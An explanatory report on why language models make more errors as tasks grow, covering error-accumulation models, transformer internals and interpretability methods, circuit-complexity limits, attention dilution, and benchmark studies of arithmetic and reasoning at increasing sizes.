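# Why language models fail on more complicated tasks: how the way an answer is computed inside the model relates to error

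## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They tend to solve small versions of a task but fail on larger ones, with longer numbers, more steps of reasoning or more items to keep track of. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that the GPT-4 of that year got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer. Newer models can handle larger versions before they fail. On a task that only requires keeping a running total, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering could complete more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next-best model.

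One possible reason is how the model computes its answer. Suppose two systems both add small numbers without error. The column system adds the rightmost digits, writes one digit, carries the rest and moves left, as children learn to do in school. The pattern system uses many rules about features of the input. For example, a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a sum ending in 5, and a number in the high forties plus a number in the high thirties gives a sum in the eighties. Both systems answer 85 for 47 + 38, and no test on two-digit sums would distinguish them.

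The two systems can fail in different ways on 47,382,915 + 38,164,207, which equals 85,547,122. The column system now needs eight columns, and a single slip produces a recognisable error. If it drops the first carry, the answer is 85,547,112, which is exactly ten too low. The pattern system still gets the final 2 and the leading 85, because its rules about endings and rough size still apply. It has no rule that fixes the middle digits, so it guesses them, and the resulting errors don't look like dropped carries.

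The hypothesis is that language models fail on larger tasks because of their internal strategy, which is the sequence of computations that leads from input to answer. This strategy may differ from the method the model describes in its output. Researchers have found pattern rules of roughly this kind in real models doing arithmetic.

"Algorithm" has more than one meaning in this debate. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should put far more work into finding out which algorithms models use. They take the usual definition, a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. By that definition the pattern system runs an algorithm too. A narrower sense is more useful for explaining failure, in which an algorithm gives the right answer for every input of a task, whatever its size. A heuristic is a rule that helps only on inputs that fit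 a certain pattern. Memorisation is the recall of a stored answer to one particular input. It stops working soonest as inputs get larger, because there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but about eight thousand trillion pairs of eight-digit ones.

A correct answer does not show which of these produced it. Dziri and colleagues checked the steps a model wrote out as it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the steps.

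### Small errors that add up

The main rival explanation assumes only that every step carries the same small chance of error, so the model's strategy need not be flawed. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake, its accuracy over n steps is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, accuracy is about 37% over 100 steps and, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, drops below one half at step 69. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that success falls to a level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 693. A model could therefore follow a perfect column procedure and still fail on long numbers, and its successor could seem much more capable only because it makes fewer errors per step.

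Each assumption matters. Suppose a run that has gone wrong recovers with chance c at each step, while new errors occur with chance ε. Dziri and colleagues show that accuracy over a long run then settles at no more than c/(c + ε), or one half when c = ε. The assumption of a constant error rate is even less secure. In the running-total task, the model receives a word at each turn, looks up its number in a list and adds that number to the total. Nearly all the models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right almost every time, but when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. It declined further when the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, except in models that reason before each answer.

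Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant error rate also applies to agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, so that each agent has a half-life measured in the time a human would need. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) quotes Ord's later view that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", and argues that the data are not enough to determine whether the rate is constant. For example, if an agent has a step accuracy of 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.9 on the other half, its average success is 67% at ten steps and 45% at a hundred. Fitting a single constant rate to each figure makes the error per step appear to fall from about 4% to 0.8%, although it never changed in either half. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length, however precisely measured, cannot rule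 out an error rate that rises within a task.

Comparing the same steps in a shorter and a longer task avoids this problem. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and scored only the steps both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. So pⁿ is best treated as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes it.

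*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives a better version of the idea that slips accumulate. It assumes that a model runs a correct procedure with slightly wrong internal settings, that the resulting noise builds up over the length of the task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the noise crosses a threshold. The predicted accuracy depends on the task length c, a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, the accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is set so that accuracy is 50% at 69 steps, the two accounts compare as follows.

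| Steps | Constant error per step (p = 0.99) | Noise with a threshold (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 28% |
| 200 | 13% | 8% |

The threshold curve stays flat and then drops, which an observer could mistake for a sudden collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested it on three reasoning models and eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well almost everywhere, while pⁿ did not. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, but fitted when the prompt forced the model to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. They guess that the model had been using different procedures at different lengths, in which case its internal strategy would be part of the explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers who look inside models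 have seen different procedures used for variants of one task. Raju and Netrapalli's tests recorded only outputs, so they neither confirm the guess about Gemini nor establish that noise inside the model caused the errors where the curve fitted well.

Repeating each step gives a rough way to tell slips from a flawed strategy. If slips are independent and occur in 1% of steps, taking the majority of three tries at every step would raise accuracy over 100 steps from 37% to 97%. Voting does not help a model that gets the same step wrong each time. *LEAD* (2026) describes this case, in which one consistently wrong step makes the whole run fail even when the model is competent at all the others. In data on AI agents from the evaluation organisation METR, repeated runs of one agent on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, by a count that Zhao relays, compared with about 60% if the runs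 were independent. These data also show failures recurring on particular tasks, but they don't show why, because a task that merely makes slips more likely would produce a similar pattern.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short groups of digits. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at each position, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its own output to.

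Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. In "47 + 38 =", a head working at the equals sign could bring in the 7 and the 8. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position, and its units, called neurons, could turn "ends in 7" and "ends in 8" into "the answer ends in 5". Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic is plain addition:

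residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Because the contributions add up, researchers can ask what each component put in, and can take a contribution out again.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass is no deeper for twenty-digit numbers than for two-digit ones, although carrying across twenty columns can take ten times as many sequential steps. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes adds another forward pass, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The "steps" in pⁿ could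 therefore be either written lines or stages within a single pass.

### Four ways a task can grow

A task can become "more complicated" in at least four ways. The input can get longer, as when a model has to reverse a list of 500 words, although it can place each word without first working out where the others go. The number of dependent steps can grow. "Start with 5, then double it and subtract three, twelve times over" fits on one line but requires twelve steps in strict order. There can be more items to track, as when a list of thirty people and their home towns is followed by a question about one of them. The values can also get larger, as from 8 + 6 to 847 + 156, although each is a single addition. Ordinary tasks combine these changes. Longer numbers have larger values, fill more tokens and need more carries, so if accuracy on addition falls as the numbers get longer, the drop does not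 by itself show which of these changes caused it.

When researchers separate the number of reasoning steps from input length, accuracy falls differently with each. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed with input length up to about a hundred tokens, then dropped sharply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varies each of nine features of algebra problems, including the length of the expression and the number of dependent steps, while holding the other eight fixed.

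Without such controls, it is easy to attribute errors to the wrong cause. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, the lists of numbers in the prompt also grew longer, and those longer lists accounted for the largest single part of the loss on both models.

Dziri and colleagues draw a related distinction by writing a task as a graph of partial results. The graph's depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from the input to the answer. Its width measures how many partial results a solver has to hold at once. Two problems with the same number of operations can differ greatly in both depth and width.

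### Information that is present and information that is used

Studies of model internals rely mostly on four methods. Two read a model's internal values and two change them, and much of the disagreement over what such studies prove stems from that difference.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal values. To look for the carry in addition, a researcher would record the residual stream at the equals sign for a few thousand sums, train a probe to predict whether the ones column carries, and test it on new sums. The logit lens, which needs no training, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's state into a token. This gives the output the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model is given the sequence A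 B C A B, and the correct next token, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the final layer.

Probes and the logit lens show at most that information is present. A probe may detect something that correlates with the carry, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and check that it then does badly. Even a sound probe may detect information that no later layer uses. The logit lens may also miss information that middle layers store in a format the output step cannot decode.

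Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in a component's output. Researchers run the model on 47 + 31, which has no carry, and save the component's output. They then run the model on 47 + 38 and replace the component's output with the saved one. If the component conveys only the carry, the answer should change from 85 to 75, with the right ones digit and a tens digit one too low. A change to 78 would mean that the component conveys much more than the carry. Ablation is a cruder test, in which researchers remove a component or replace its output with an average and measure how accuracy changes. If accuracy falls on sums with a carry but not on sums without one, the model needs that component for carrying.

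When researchers switch off a component of a model, called an ablation, the result is harder to interpret if nothing changes than if something does. Quanta Magazine describes models in which many separate groups of components do the same job, and others in which the remaining parts took over the function of the part that was switched off. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model never used the component.

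Researchers combine these tests to find a circuit, a subset of components that they claim carries out a given task. They check whether the model fails at the task without the circuit, and whether the circuit still does the task when they overwrite everything outside it. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The unexplained part is a problem for a study of errors, because if a model answers 95% of sums correctly, a circuit could account for most of its behaviour without explaining any of the 5% it gets wrong.

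A model can also make an error because it fails to use information it holds internally. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), six models had to count how often an item appeared among distractors. The count and the total length of the sequence could be read along nearly perpendicular directions in the models' internal values. Yet when the models answered immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well without distractors. In three of the six models, an external readout recovered the exact count more often than the model gave it. An error in which the right quantity is present in the model but doesn't reach the output is a readout failure, and it can't be distinguished from a miscount by looking at the answers alone.

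### What an explanation of failure has to deliver

Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about model internals on five dimensions: whether the importance scores given to components match their causal effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the result to predict outputs or repair errors. These standards are sensible for any behaviour, but they don't test how errors grow with the size of a task, which is what this report needs to explain. From here on, the report uses four more specific criteria, leaving open whether any known circuit meets all of them.

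1. The model causally uses the mechanism. Patching or ablation has to change the output, and a successful probe is not enough.
2. The mechanism predicts which inputs fail, and with what wrong answer. If the carry is at fault, 47 + 38 should come out as 75 while 47 + 31 stays correct. An account based on random slips has little to offer here.
3. The mechanism predicts how errors grow as the task becomes more complicated, along a named dimension. The formula pⁿ already does this with a single fitted number, so a mechanistic account should either match the curve better or derive that number from the model's internals.
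4. Changing the mechanism changes the errors. If repairing the carry turns the 75s into 85s and leaves unrelated mistakes where they were, the mechanism was the cause of those errors.

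## What theory says a transformer can compute

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a step that depends on another step's result has to happen in a later layer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can do in sequence. Many tasks that look sequential need fewer layers than they seem to, because they can be rearranged so that most of the work happens in parallel.

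### Following a ball through a series of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 5, and finally 1 and 3. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through each swap in order, to positions 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2 and 2. This takes one step per swap, so a transformer that used one layer for each step would need 64 layers to follow 64 swaps.

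The other method starts by working out what each pair of swaps does to all five positions, without tracking the ball. Swapping 1 with 2 and then 2 with 3 sends a ball in position 1 to position 3, a ball in 2 to 1, and a ball in 3 to 2, while balls in 4 and 5 stay put. We can write this as a list of destinations, 31245. The four pairs are independent, so a parallel machine can process them all at once and then combine the results in pairs again.

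| Round | Destinations of positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31245, 12453, 21354, 35142 |
| 2 | 41253, 53124 |
| 3 | 25341 |

The last list sends position 1 to position 2, the same result as the slow method. Each round halves the number of lists, so 8 swaps take three rounds, 64 take six and a thousand take ten.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call constructions like this shortcuts. They study finite automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and update their state with each input symbol. In the cup game, the states are the positions of the ball. A shortcut produces the same states as the automaton, but its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input.

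Brute force can also reduce the number of layers needed. A network could process 64 swaps in eight layers by looking up eight at a time, but five cups allow ten different swaps, so the lookup table would need 100 million entries. The tree avoids the need for such a large table. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and with a width that depends only on the number of states. In each round, an attention head fetches the neighbouring block's list and the MLP layer combines the two lists. An exact shortcut gives the right state for every input of the length it was built for, so it is not a heuristic.

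### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Some tasks need no extra layers as the input gets longer. Whether a light is on after a series of presses on its switch depends only on whether the number of presses is odd. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer is enough for this task. Attention adds up the presses, and the MLP determines whether the total is odd.

The carries in long addition can also be computed in parallel, even though the process looks sequential. A column creates a carry if its two digits sum to at least 10, and passes on an incoming carry if they sum to exactly 9. So a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right creates one and every column in between sums to 9. This condition can be checked for all columns at the same time. A lack of layers therefore does not explain why a model fails at long addition, although a model that has learned to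 carry column by column could still run out of layers.

Complexity theorists call the class of problems solvable in this highly parallel way TC0, and define it using circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. If k = 3, the inputs 110011 produce a 1, because four of them are 1. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it at every input length, using the same number of layers for every length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Addition and multiplication of long numbers are both in TC0.

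*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that, in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, assuming each internal number has at most about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the proof replaces every operation inside a layer with a small stack of gates, so a fixed number of layers becomes a fixed number of stacks. The most demanding operation, attention's average over n numbers, requires threshold gates.

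Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far more precision than anyone could use in practice. Less precision makes transformers weaker. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a constant number of bits of precision fall into AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack threshold gates and can't decide, for inputs of arbitrary length, whether most of the bits are 1.

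Real models use a constant number of bits per number, often 16 or 32, so strictly speaking the weaker class applies to them. The difference is harder to judge at practical lengths. Numbering every position in a window of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits, which is more than a single 16-bit number can hold, but a model can spread the information over several numbers.

### Why five objects are the hard case

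The tree still needs more layers as the number of swaps grows, but with three cups, a fixed number of layers is enough. Every arrangement of three cups is a rotation of the row, with or without a reversal. A network can count the swaps so far to tell whether the row is reversed at each step, then add up the rotations, giving each a plus or minus sign depending on the reversal. The arrangements of four cups can be broken down in a similar way, with more stages. Liu and colleagues prove that a depth that doesn't depend on the input length is enough for every automaton that decomposes into such counters and resettable memory cells.

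With five cups, the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce form a mathematical group, known as A5, that cannot be split into counters. David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. So no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision and polynomial width can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

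Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC0 equals the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, even though proving that those two differ would be a weaker result. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) also uses a permutation task on five values as its hard case, and its argument depends on the same assumption that the first two classes differ.

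Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled a related question about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is defined by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products over all possible choices. The proof shows that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

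For the permanent, however, a limit on transformers holds without any unproved assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 result by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside the strictest version of TC0, in which one very simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Chiang places transformers inside that version, so no fixed-depth transformer can compute the permanent for matrices of every size in a single pass. For more everyday tasks, such as tracking swaps, the impossibility still depends on an unproved assumption.

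### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes out its steps doesn't need a tree. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each forward pass only has to read the latest position and apply the next swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps for different numbers of written tokens.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
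|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any finite automaton, including five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal's own bound allows a small gain, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a tighter bound that keeps softmax transformers, the ordinary kind, within TC0. For a long sequential task, the number of notes has to grow with the number of steps.

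The positive results come from a construction in which the model simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer with a tape, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. The model cannot store the tape, so it works out the symbol at the current position by adding up the machine's past movements, finding the last time the machine was at that position, and reading the symbol the machine wrote then.

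This construction assumes that each attention head divides its weight exactly evenly among the best-matching positions and gives the rest none, that no position attends to itself, and that layers can normalise selected parts of the residual stream. The upper limits hold without these idealisations. The general point also doesn't seem to depend on exact attention, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if they can write without limit.

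These results describe what a transformer could compute without error under some setting of its weights, but a trained model can make a mistake at any step it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

A model can also gain depth without writing tokens, by running its layers repeatedly on their own output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports proofs that such looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can with the same number of iterations, and that they can do more when that number is only logarithmic. In the cups example, each loop can do a full round of the tree on all the blocks in parallel, whereas each written token records only one result.

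### How shortcuts break outside the training data

Training may not find a shortcut even if one exists. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one that tracks permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because that result concerns sequences of unlimited length, and a tree over 100 symbols needs only seven rounds.

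The models did much worse when the data changed. On the light-switch task, half of the symbols in the training sequences were presses. Accuracy fell when the researchers raised or lowered that share, and dropped sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suspected that the models counted the presses and had learned which totals were odd only among those familiar from training. A random sequence of 100 symbols contains 80 or more presses less than once in a billion times, so a million training sequences would almost certainly not include one. Sorting the errors by the number of presses showed that the models did fail at unfamiliar counts.

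A step-by-step method doesn't need the total, because it only flips between on and off. In these tests, a recurrent network, which updates a stored state one symbol at a time, stayed at 100% accuracy, as did a transformer trained to write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens. This suggests the internal strategy matters, although Liu and colleagues inspected only some attention patterns and do not claim to know what their networks computed. A partly learned shortcut can behave like a heuristic even though the complete version would be exact.

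### Attention dilution

A growing input can cause trouble even when depth is no obstacle. An attention head gives each position a score e and turns the scores into weights that sum to one with the softmax function:

weight of item i = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The exponential is never zero, so every irrelevant item gets a small share of the weight. If one item scores δ points higher than each of the n − 1 others, its weight is exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1).

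In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in the open model Gemma 2B when processing about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.69 across the attention heads, with a maximum of 14.78. The formula can be used to calculate, from gaps of these sizes, the maximum weight that any single item could receive.

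| Items | Gap of 5.69 | Gap of 14.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

Veličković and colleagues prove that a head that attends to the whole input cannot stay focused on a few items as the input grows without limit. The model's vocabulary is finite and its layers are continuous functions, so the attention scores stay between fixed limits however long the input is. If those limits are δ apart, no item in an input of n items can have a weight above exp(δ)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In an experiment, a single head trained to find the largest of up to 16 items focused sharply on the right one at those sizes, but its attention spread out as the researchers kept doubling the number of items.

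How soon dilution matters depends on the attention head. The largest gap in Gemma 7B was 32.74, and at that gap it would take more than 100 trillion items to push the top weight below one half. A low weight also may not cause an error right away, because later layers may still detect a contribution of 7%. But δ can be measured in a real model, so dilution at least gives a prediction for inputs of a given size, which the depth bounds do not.

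Dilution is also a problem for the tree of swaps, where each head has to fetch exactly one neighbouring block. The two theorems are compatible because Liu and colleagues construct a separate network for each input length and can use larger weights for longer inputs, while Veličković and colleagues consider one network with fixed weights, which is what a deployed model is.

### From theorems to a model of a given size

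Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply to sufficiently large inputs and don't prevent a real transformer from solving small instances of hard problems. The theorems don't determine how large is sufficient, and rough estimates vary widely. A 32-layer model that uses the tree and needs two layers per round has room for 16 rounds, enough for 65,536 swaps. If it needs four layers per round and spends half of its layers on reading the prompt and preparing the answer, it has room for four rounds, enough for 16 swaps. A 32-layer model that follows the ball step by step, at two layers per swap, can also handle 16 swaps.

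So failure at 20 swaps could mean that the model has too few layers, that it uses a sequential method where a parallel one would have worked, or that training produced neither method. The estimate also assumes that the model uses its layers, but *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that later layers often contribute much less than earlier ones. For counting, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that no theoretical result predicts or rules out success at any particular length, so the limit has to be measured.

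## How accuracy falls as tasks grow

To find a model's limit, researchers generate versions of a task at many sizes and record how often the model answers correctly and what errors it makes. This method works on any model, including commercial ones whose internal values outsiders can't read. Many of these studies also infer the model's internal strategy, but those inferences are much less secure than the accuracy figures.

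### Multiplication as a graph of partial results

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. They represented each calculation as a graph of partial results. In the graph for 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a written 3 and a carried 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 makes 34, and the answer is 343. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost zero as the graphs grew.

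After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it still failed on larger ones. It also failed on larger problems when it was trained on written-out steps, and when training was extended to 60 passes through the problems, at a cost of $50,000.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they saw in training. For each partial result a model wrote down, they counted how often the same computation, including the steps leading to it, had appeared in the training data. The counts were much higher for problems the model got right. However, a mistaken step can't match any correct training example, so wrong answers would get lower counts even if the model used a general method and occasionally made a mistake. They also found that wrong partial results came more often from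 a correct operation on an earlier wrong result than from a new mistake, but a single early mistake in a long multiplication would also produce this pattern.

Correct answers that followed faulty steps are harder to attribute to slips. They suggest that the model got the answer some other way, such as by recall. Dziri and colleagues also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get without doing the full computation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models learned these patterns, so a wrong product could still have the correct first or last digit.

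### Newer models on the same tasks

The GitHub user sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, asked 67 models for seven products, five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but the test program had rounded the expected value and could have marked a correct answer wrong. The test has only one product per size, and the digits of the largest pair run in sequence, which makes that product more likely than most to appear in training text.

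*Beyond Accuracy* reports less favourable results from April 2026. Frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all of the models failed at 15.

Raju and Netrapalli asked three reasoning models to do the list-selection task and to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. For the list task, the prompt included the full procedure, so the models didn't have to find one. Accuracy still fell with length, following the curve that their noise model predicts. They therefore dispute that such failures show a limit on models' ability to combine steps. The choice of procedure also affected accuracy. When told to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt.

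So the 2023 figures no longer describe what models can do, but accuracy still declines at larger sizes.

### Changed numbers and added clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school word problems from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Changing the names had little effect on accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the original problems to 79% on the new versions, but GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than on typical new versions, possibly because the originals had leaked into their training data. The evidence for this drop is weak, because a score on 100 questions is uncertain by several percentage points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop isn't significant under a statistical test that other researchers consider more suitable.

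Lengthening the problems has a much larger effect. The researchers removed one clause from the problems or added one or two. In a separate version, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 65% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma2-27B | 90% | 88% | 81% | 63% | 30% |
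| GPT-4o | 94% | 95% | 94% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 94% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 77% |

For the weaker models, each added clause lowered accuracy more than the one before. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern matching, since the number of steps grows only linearly. But the added clauses differ in difficulty. In their example about the price of a phone call, the first changes the rate per minute again, while the second adds a discount that applies only if the bill exceeds $10. The drop also disappears for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which suggests that the drop wasn't due to a general limit of language models.

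Adding an irrelevant statement to math problems lowered o1-preview's accuracy. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has and includes the irrelevant detail that five of them were smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

### Simple tasks made longer

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built tasks that become more tedious as they grow, but that a patient person could still do. The models counted words in a passage, evaluated logical formulas, solved word problems and planned trips. Except in the logic task, a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The table compares small and large versions of each task.

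| Task | Change in size | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count six words | Passage of at least 50 words → 150 | 100% → 95% | 95% → 35% | 75% → 30% |
| Evaluate a formula | Nesting depth 4 → 12 | 98% → 43% | 98% → 38% | 68% → 35% |
| Word problem with distractions | 1 irrelevant person → 6, plus 60 irrelevant sentences | 50% → 30% | 75% → 35% | 58% → 0% |
| Plan a trip among 20 cities | Visit 5 cities → 8 | 100% → 75% | 55% → 5% | 6% → 0% |

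Most settings had only 20 problems, so small differences mean little. The formula task offered four options, so random guessing would score 25%. All three models scored fairly close to that at depth 12.

Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to several causes: accumulated errors, overlooked details in long texts, losing track of changing quantities, copying mistakes, unfamiliar wording, and the way models split words into tokens. They also describe models that guessed instead of computing. On trip planning, some tried a few routes and declared the task impossible. On the logic questions, models looked for quick ways to eliminate options, a method that works only on small formulas. This limit explains why accuracy falls with size, but the researchers found the method in the models' written reasoning, which may differ from the strategy they used internally.

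Newer models have also raised some of these limits. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored at least 99% on causal reasoning problems at every depth from 0 to 10.

### The shape of the curve

If every step has the same small chance of error, accuracy falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found roughly this in five reasoning models from one family. When the models added up n numbers between 0 and 100, accuracy fell in proportion to exp(−n/ν), towards a low floor. The scale ν was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, which corresponds to error rates of about 3.7% and 0.3% per number.

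The decline in accuracy may not mean that these models carry out a sound procedure and sometimes make mistakes. Laber and colleagues found a similar decline when the models only had to return the item at a given position in a list. That task doesn't require a chain of results, although a reasoning model may count along the list. Also, both statistical models they compared assume exponential decay, whereas Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant error rate fitted their own data badly.

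Very different strategies can produce the same accuracy curve. Suppose a system adds numbers column by column using stored answers. Each column has two digits and either a carry or no carry, so there are 200 possible cases. If the system has the wrong answer for two of them, it fails on about 1% of columns, and its accuracy on sums with n columns is about 0.99ⁿ. A system that follows a correct procedure but slips at random in 1% of columns has the same curve. The first system makes the same mistakes whenever those two cases come up, and correcting the two stored answers would fix it.

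Sudden drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret. They can occur when accumulated noise crosses a threshold or when the model switches from computing to guessing. The scoring method also changes the shape of the accuracy curve. A model that succeeds in 37% of attempts scores 90% if one success in five attempts is enough. Average accuracy over many problems can decline smoothly even if each problem has its own sharp limit.

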